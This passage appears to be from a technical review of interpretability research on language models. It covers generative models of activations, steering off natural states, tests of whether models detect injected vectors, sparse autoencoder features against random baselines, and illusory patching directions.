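Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, learn the distribution without assuming that it has a particular shape. They recorded a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web text, and mixed each activation h with Gaussian noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t)h + tε

Given zₜ and t, a second network learns to predict ε − h, the direction from the activation h to the noise ε. Generating a new activation starts from pure noise (t = 1) and takes many small steps against the predicted direction until t = 0.

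They then compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones, and did the same for activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. Two samples of real activations also differ a little, which sets a floor for the Fréchet distance:

| Model | Floor | Diffusion model | SAE reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The SAE had the easier task, because it started from real activations and the diffusion model started from noise. In the smaller model, the diffusion model's distance above the floor was still about a sixth of the SAE's. In the larger model, it was more than three quarters of the SAE's, so Luo and colleagues overstate the result when they call the generated activations nearly indistinguishable from real ones. They also show that generated and real activations overlap when plotted along the first two principal components,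 but the SAE's reconstructions overlap with real ones in the same way.

A test inside Llama 8B is more convincing. Real activations were mixed half and half with noise, denoised, and put back into the model. The model's next-token prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. Denoising therefore preserves most of what the later layers need, at least for unsteered activations.

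The diffusion loss, which is the network's error in predicting ε − h, can also score a single activation, and a high loss suggests that the activation is unusual. But the network processes one token's activation at a time, so an activation can score as typical even if it doesn't fit the preceding text. The score also depends on the training text, so an ordinary activation from a kind of text that is rare on the web might score as unusual.

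### Correcting a steered state

Luo and colleagues use the diffusion model to correct steering. They compute the steered activation h + αv, mix it half and half with noise, and denoise it from t = 0.5 in 20 steps. More noise would allow a stronger correction but would erase more of the steered activation.

They applied this correction to 500 SAE directions, to persona vectors, and to differences of means for sentiment. At the same fluency, the corrected states expressed the intended concept more strongly. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation, and diffusion models trained with more computation helped more. The corrected text could still be poor. In one comparison for the evil persona, a language model judge gave a fluency score of 34 out of 100 to both the corrected version at strength 3 and the uncorrected version at strength 2.

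If the steering effect survives denoising, a more typical state also produces it, so it doesn't depend entirely on the unnatural part of the steered state. This is good evidence against the view that steering works only by breaking the model. It is weaker evidence that the original vector corresponds to a concept, because denoising may have changed the direction, and even a typical state can act through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

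A two-coordinate example shows how the direction can change. Suppose activations are Gaussian, with variance one in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between them, as in the earlier comparison of probes and steering vectors. With half noise, exact denoising multiplies a displacement along a principal component with variance s² by

s / √(s² + 1)

The displacement (1, 0) is the sum of ½(1, 1) and ½(1, −1). The variance is 1.9 along the first component and 0.1 along the second, so they are scaled by 0.81 and 0.30. The resulting displacement is (0.56, 0.25), which is more than a third shorter than the original, points about 25° away from it, and also changes the second coordinate.

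The correction mostly removes movement in directions where natural activations vary little. If a steering vector is partly an artifact and partly aligned with something real, the corrected displacement may contain mainly the real part. Successful steering with that displacement would then be weak evidence about the original vector. Measuring the angle between the original and corrected displacements, and also correcting randomly steered states, would help show whether this has happened. *UniSteer* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a generative model that moves activations according to a written description of the wanted behavior.

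Denoising can itself shift a model's outputs in one direction, even without steering. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, applied the same method to a model of protein sequences and included a control with no steering. They repeatedly masked a tenth of a protein and let the model fill it in. Without denoising, water-repelling proteins became less water-repelling and water-attracting ones became more water-repelling, as expected if both drift toward a typical composition. With denoising, both kinds became more water-repelling, by 0.54 and 1.15 units on a scale where natural proteins have a standard deviation of 0.46.

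Hinjos and Urcelay therefore subtracted the effect of steering down from the effect of steering up, which cancels any effect that is the same in both directions. At a moderate strength, the difference was 1.58 units with the denoiser's correction and undetectable without it. The correction made steering more effective, but a comparison without the unsteered control would have attributed some of the denoiser's own effect to the vector.

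They also used the diffusion loss as a distance measure. It rose from 0.87 for unsteered activations to 1.74 at the highest steering strength, and one correction brought it back to 0.94. But when they ran the finished proteins through the model again, proteins generated with corrected steering produced activations no more typical than those generated with uncorrected steering. Each of these activations, however unusual, has an exact pre-image, which is the finished protein that produced it.

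### Why a straight path can leave the natural states

Suppose a model reads a list of numbers and predicts the next one. For one list its prediction is a bell curve with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, and for another it is the same curve centered on 700. If the model's state listed the probability of each number, the state halfway between the two would be the average of the two curves, with peaks at 300 and 700, a dip at 500, and a standard deviation of about 224. As with the Gaussian kernel, this differs from the state that a list centered on 500 would produce, which would have a single peak at 500.

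The straight path would stay natural throughout if the state listed the logarithms of the probabilities. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and the average of two equally curved parabolas is another one, centered halfway between them. Whether the path between two natural endpoints is also natural therefore depends on how the model encodes the quantity.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.2 1B as it predicted numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. The researchers subtracted the average activations for a mean of 300 from those for a mean of 700, then added half the difference to activations for 300. When the predicted mean reached 500, the spread was far too wide. Steering along a curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means kept the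 spread close to 100.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that straight steering pushes activations off the manifold, but they show only that the activations leave the curve for a standard deviation of 100. The model also predicts a wide spread without steering, both when the numbers in its prompt are widely spread and for a while after they switch abruptly from around 300 to around 700. Straight steering might produce activations similar to those for one of these prompts. If so, the vector changed both the mean and the spread but led to a fairly natural state. Measuring the distance between the steered activations and those from the prompts would test this.

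Wurgaft and colleagues judged how natural steering was by the model's output. For the weekday questions, they fitted a curve through the model's ordinary answer probabilities and measured how far steering moved the probabilities from that curve. The total deviation was 0.93 when steering followed a straight path through the activations and 0.34 when it followed a curve fitted to them. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the deviation was 2.8 times as large along straight paths.

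They also searched for activations that would make the output follow its natural curve. The activations they found followed the curve fitted to natural activations better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). This matters because the search optimized only the output, within a space of 32 principal components. But both curves are interpolated between averages for the same seven answers, and Gupta and colleagues found few natural activations between those averages.

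In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned, and explicitly avoid claiming that a true one exists. They note that each task supplies only a few hundred distinct facts, in about 21 wordings each. Their method learns distances between activations from differences in the model's output, so nobody has to label the activations or specify that weekdays form a loop. Its paths gave more natural outputs than the fitted curve for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages. Curved paths often work better than straight ones, but the evidence doesn't establish that any one curve is the model's own.

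### Validity that decays with strength

*Why Steering Works* turns the idea of leaving natural activations into a formula. It assumes that the later layers process a steered state less reliably as the steering strength m moves away from some favorable value m₀:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

The validity D is 1 at m₀ and falls toward zero, at a rate set by L and p. The paper then distinguishes preference, the model's tendency toward the target concept, from utility, its ability to give a valid answer at all. The log odds of the two are

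preference: (am + c)D(m) + b

utility: kD(m) + b′

where the other letters are fitted constants. For small m, D stays near 1 and preference rises in a straight line, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Further out the decay takes over. With a = 1, L = 4, p = 1 and the remaining constants in the preference formula set to zero, preference is 0.8 at strength 1, 1.0 at strength 2, 0.8 at strength 4 and 0.47 at strength 8. So a stronger push can eventually produce less of the concept as well as worse text.

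The formulas fit the measured curves for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B with R² above 0.95 in most settings. The same shapes appeared when the researchers scaled changes to the model's weights instead of adding a vector. But a good fit is unsurprising, because D alone has six adjustable numbers, three for positive strengths and three for negative ones. The paper never measures how far the activations are from natural ones, so any other cause of a smooth decline would fit equally well.

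The paper defines utility as the combined probability of two fixed answers to each question, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Utility therefore falls when the model writes nonsense, but also when it gives a good answer in different words. The steady rise in diffusion loss that Hinjos and Urcelay measured supports the assumption that stronger steering moves activations further from natural ones, though only in a protein model. To test the whole account, researchers would have to measure distance and utility on the same steered states and check whether distance predicts the decline in utility better than steering strength does.

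### Can a model detect an injected vector?

Researchers can also look for unnatural states by asking the model. Lindsey introduced the standard test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experimenter tells the model that it may receive an injected "thought", adds a concept vector to its activations in some trials, and asks whether it detects anything. Anthropic's production models almost never reported an injected thought in trials without one.

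*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B with vectors for 500 concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to detect injections and tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had detected 7.9 percent of injections before training.

| Model | Injections detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
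| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B trained to detect injections | 95.5% | 0% |

Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one, so its 40 percent reporting rate is not evidence that it could detect them. Even a detection rate well above the false-positive rate can be misleading, because an injected vector may make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that this bias fully explained the apparent success in its yes-or-no test. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same bias in Llama 3.1 8B by also asking questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater?", but notes that larger models may not have it.

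In Gemma, for 23 percent of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between their vectors triggered detection whether it was added or subtracted. This is harder to explain by a single "yes" direction, because a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection if it depended on that direction alone. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

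A model's report of an injected thought doesn't show that ordinary input couldn't have produced its activations. In some trials in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. They added no vector in these trials, so every activation came from ordinary text, but Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B still often reported an injected thought. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models still couldn't reliably tell these trials from ones with an injected vector.

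A model's failure to detect a steering vector also doesn't show that the steered state is natural. The models Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained responded to directions similar to those in their training. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was at least 64 percent for vectors whose cosine similarity to the training method's vector was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9 percent for those below 0.3. The model correctly rejected random vectors of equal length 94 percent of the time, but its training had included random vectors, so it had probably learned to ignore them.

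According to the researchers' analysis, random vectors should be easy to detect. The best linear detector's signal is proportional to a vector's Mahalanobis length, which is large for random vectors because they lie partly in directions where natural activations hardly vary. The model therefore was not using distance from natural activations to detect vectors.

A model might also detect steering because the steered state doesn't fit its context. Even when a vector exactly reproduces another prompt's state at one position, the text and the earlier states still come from the original prompt.

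## Dictionary features compared with random baselines

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without concept labels, so a feature that matches a concept may reflect something about the network. The match could also come from the SAE's training, the structure of the text, or chance. Researchers have begun to measure how often these other causes produce matches by comparing trained features with random ones.

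### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

The strongest positive evidence comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was, on average, the most active feature in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data came only from text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge.

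Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Misspelled variables in three programming languages activated it, as did division by zero, but a typo in English prose did not. Amplifying the feature on correct code made the model produce an error message. A third feature was active on functions that add numbers, even those that only call another function to do the adding. Amplifying it made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

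So some inputs project strongly on these directions, and those inputs share a concept. The interventions show that later layers respond to the direction in a way that matches the concept, even in texts where the feature was inactive. They don't fully settle whether the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, because ordinary inputs never push a feature to ten times its maximum. There is more direct evidence that the network uses the addition feature, which was among the ten features with the strongest estimated influence on the output when the model processed code involving addition.

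Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because they were clear. They found that randomly chosen features were more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons, but they didn't compare the features with random directions. They also acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether features reflect the model's computation.

### What the training objective rewards

Their SAEs minimize the average over activations of

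|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, the fᵢ are the coefficients, the dᵢ are the dictionary directions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on active features. Neither term involves the later layers, so training gives no direct reward for finding directions that the network uses.

The objective can favor the wrong directions even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a network has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are present at strength one, so the activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with the two true directions reconstructs it exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), that entry alone can reconstruct the activation with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by learning a combined direction for two features that often occur together.

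### Recovering known features

Artificial data makes it easiest to measure how often this goes wrong, because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number of coefficients for every activation, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka let the number vary.

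In the more realistic of two settings, a few features were common and most were rare. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

The low recovery figures are less damning because nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent, so an SAE that misses most features can still capture a large share of occurrences.

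The poor recovery is harder to excuse in the simpler setting, where all features were equally common. BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance there but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so an almost perfect dictionary existed and the other methods failed to find it.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

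- In the frozen decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each one.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's vectors are random and never change, so a random projection decides which inputs activate a feature. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the dictionary directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

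Three of their tests go beyond reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict whether other texts activate it. Sparse probing tries to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the one or few most relevant features. Both tests check whether the inputs that activate a feature share a concept. Causal editing checks whether the network uses the features by replacing selected feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". This should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language Parisians speak.

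The headline results are close. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the last two baseline figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
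|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. These differences were significant even with only three runs per version.

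The causal editing score averages whether an edit changed the intended fact and whether it left the other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would fail the first test and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it. In the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there are uninformative.

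Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for these two tests. It scored lowest on one-feature probing, and only about 30 percent of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7. That is still a lot for random projections, and it fits the earlier finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top sentences for random directions in BERT usually look coherent.

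### How much random directions can explain

The frozen decoder in the table depends partly on the network, because its random directions follow the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, it explained 43 percent of the variance, an amount that chance can account for.

In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between a random direction and a given activation has a standard deviation of 1/48. The SAE can choose about 160 directions from 73,728. The best 160 all have cosines at least 2.85 standard deviations above zero, and their squared cosines add up to S ≈ 0.69. Adding them together in proportion to their cosines explains a share

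S / (1 + S) ≈ 0.41

of the activation's squared length. A large dictionary of meaningless directions can therefore rebuild a fair part of any activation, provided that the encoder picks the right ones.

The soft-frozen decoder does much better, but it isn't fully random either. One of its directions can become

0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r that training selects. Its cosine with u is 0.6, about 29 times the typical cosine between random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out a cosine of 0.8 with the concept, but not one of 0.6. If the later layers mostly ignore the random part, such a direction could edit the model about as well as u itself.

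Under a stricter limit, which requires a cosine of 0.95, the learned part can have a length of at most 0.31. The causal editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-feature probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops suggest that the tests are insensitive to exactly where the directions point.

### When the metric is at fault

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. A test that can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a mostly random one may be too crude to detect a real difference.

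In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated evaluations on the same SAE with new random seeds. The one-feature probing score varied enough that a difference between two single runs is reliable only above 0.035, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is too small to be reliable. For interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small.

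On artificial data with known features, probing scores rose with the true quality of the SAE but soon reached their ceiling. With 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE was more than 99 percent accurate at detecting single features, although the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. A perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 imperfect ones on another benchmark, which was meant to measure how well an SAE separates a concept from a spurious correlate.

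If a metric is too crude to be evidence against SAEs, high scores on it also don't support the claim that SAEs find the network's features.

More demanding tests do separate trained features from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match biomedical terms. On a scale where 1 means that the right match always ranks first, a random dictionary of the same size scored 0.10 to 0.13 lower than the trained one, and it also did worse than the original activations. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the random dictionary had the right average number of active features but a much lower median. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), SAE features predicted the outcomes of clinical trials better than an equal number of random directions.

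How an SAE compares with random directions depends on the test. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a transformer that models patients' disease histories. Random directions beat the SAE on some measures of how strongly a feature is associated with particular patients or contexts, but they left 67 percent of the variance unexplained, while the SAE left 0.2 percent.

### Features of an untrained network

A different control randomizes the network instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only when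 every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that the token had no consistent representation.

The structure probably comes from the text. Any one word is rare, and a random network still turns repeated words into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for each word. Such a feature corresponds to a real property of the input, and the inputs that activate it have something in common. But the random network has learned nothing, so the interpretability score can't show that a feature has a role in learned computation.

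Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. This makes the Golden Gate Bridge feature more convincing. The bridge's English and Chinese names and a photograph of it have no tokens in common, and nothing in a random network would lead it to represent them alike.

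### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the network's own features, training it again from a different random starting point should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing features one to one between SAEs trained from different starting points. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 30 percent of features were shared in an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent in a smaller SAE trained on Pythia 160M.

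Many features with no close counterpart in the other SAE were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Still, 30 percent is far above chance. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so the shared features must reflect something in the activations. That could still be the structure of the text, since both SAEs learned from the same data.

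Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75 percent, higher than in the earlier study, which used larger dictionaries and a stricter definition of a match. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

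They argue that many unstable features come from an arbitrary choice of axes. The plane of a circle, for example, has no preferred pair of axes, so different runs can produce different directions that span the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features did occupy similar subspaces from run to run. But the effective dimension of those subspaces was about 60 percent of the whole space's dimension, so this agreement is much looser than finding the same plane.

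Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that only a few features are present at a time, in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that the list of features is essentially unique, because any shorter list would need at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. They also prove that an SAE too small for the whole list should recover the most common features first, if it is trained with suitable sparsity and its reconstruction is close enough to the best possible.

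Korznikov's artificial data fit this prediction when some features were much more common than others. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK was too far from the best reconstruction for the theorem to apply.

In two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of features matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components. Agreement across collections makes it less likely that a feature is a quirk of one of them, but doesn't show that later layers use the feature. Peng and colleagues treat the existence of a fixed list as a hypothesis to test.

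### Features that are active too often

Some suspected artifacts have turned out to be meaningful. SAE training rewards sparse features, but some features are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and researchers had proposed penalties to eliminate them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by these dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again, so the source of these features is in the activations.

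Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two entries to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. Some pairs track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant almost everywhere. Another pair is closely linked to how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing a direction from that pair changed the uncertainty, but the change was smaller when the model's final normalization was held fixed, which suggests that the direction acts partly through that normalization.

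Other pairs are interpretable only within one text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such pairs moved the continuation toward the topic that the feature had marked in the same text. The inputs that activate these features share no fixed concept, but the features affect the output consistently. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, so some of the rest may be artifacts.

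### Features that detect and features that produce

Poor steering results can also come from picking the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens its dictionary direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how probable these 20 tokens become when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt.

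Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In Gemma 2, features in early layers mostly had high input scores, while those in late layers mostly had high output scores. One early-layer feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it did nothing at first and then made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of zero, but amplifying it produced coherent sentences about hair.

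Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. For Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues report gains of two to three times over earlier SAE results, but part of the gain came from other differences in method. Their strictest filter raised the score of their own features from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another, while prompting scored about 1.07. They found that random subsets of features did no better than the full set, but they didn't test random directions. The result does show that the inputs that most activate a feature poorly predict its effect on the output.

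A network may use a feature even if the feature has a low output score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma 2 2B on inputs where they were naturally active, which tests ordinary use more directly than amplification does. Removing the same feature rarely changed the output in the same direction across contexts. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often affected the output in only a few directions. The effects of features linked to copying or rule-following were mostly scattered, as expected if such features support an operation and the text supplies the word to copy. No single set of tokens could describe the effect of such a feature, even if the network used it every time it copied.

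## Interventions that succeed through a pathway ordinary inputs never use

Patching or amplifying a direction can produce exactly the predicted output through connections that stay inactive on every ordinary input. Researchers often treat a successful intervention as the best evidence that a network uses the direction to carry a concept. When the effect depends on such connections, they draw the wrong conclusion about how the network normally works.

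### A correct output from two irrelevant coordinates

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a tiny network. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is

2h₂ + h₃

The coordinate h₂ is zero on every input, so the output, x, comes from h₃ alone. The coordinate h₁ varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but no input changes it, so they call its direction dormant.

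Now we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two irrelevant coordinates. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their components along this direction differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. The same thing happens for any pair of inputs.

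The patch works because it uses the difference between the inputs in h₁ to move h₂ by the same amount, which changes the output. Patching h₁ alone has no effect, and patching h₂ alone replaces zero with zero. No input produces the patched state, because every input gives h₂ = 0. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions whose patches change the output correctly, so it could return this direction with a perfect score.

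### A direction in an uninvolved layer of GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave it incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

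The researchers used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A loss of 100 percent means the model on average no longer prefers either name, and a larger loss means it prefers the wrong one.

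| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space can't affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. Patching the MLP's entire activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. They ran the same test on the residual stream direction, using the dimensions that three of the later heads read as a proxy for the readable part, and the direction kept nearly all of its effect. This direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' selection of a name is most sensitive.

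Makelov and colleagues expect this problem to be common. An MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream receives their signal, so some direction in its hidden activations will correlate with that signal. The MLP's output weights can also write to nearly any direction in the residual stream. DAS can combine these two properties in one direction, even if the MLP has no role in the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

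They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the model's factual answers, for example making it say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These directions, too, stopped working without their disconnected part. Patching along such a direction is nearly equivalent to making a small edit to the layer's weights, which would explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

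### Are such directions illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as discoveries about distributed representations. Natural activations often vary in dimensions that the next weights map to zero, so a good direction may well have a component in those dimensions, and a test that penalizes this will reject good directions.

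Their example is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true one. Its component along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

This figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues scale the readable part to length one and patch along the line it spans. This restores the full effect, giving an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss worse. The illusory direction also passes the test, because the tiny network has a single output and so only one readable direction, which means the readable parts of both directions lie along the same line. The test therefore can't separate true directions from illusory ones in this network. In GPT-2, where an MLP has 768 readable dimensions,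 the test did distinguish the two learned directions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, while DAS had reached about 85 percent on another task in their own work. They interpret the 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so patching one component is significant if it removes almost half of the preference for the correct name, and patching three such components would change the answer.

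This dispute is partly about which claim the patch is meant to support. Everyone agrees that moving the activation along the MLP direction changes the output, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model. The claim that this MLP normally carries the information is much harder to defend, because the method also succeeds on an MLP with random weights.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and whose effects cancel. They think this is less likely, because the effects would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers.

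### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues treat the problem more generally. They call a state divergent if it lies outside the natural activations for the class that an intervention is meant to imitate, and distinguish two kinds of divergence by their effects on later layers.

Divergence from the states that inputs produce is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers' output. This is the case when the divergence lies in dimensions that later layers don't use, but it can also happen in dimensions they do use. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, and the next layer uses only the sign of the second. Replacing a large positive value of the second coordinate with a small positive one creates a combination that no input produces, but the next layer's output stays the same.

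Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a difference of means. Three units read a state with four coordinates:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

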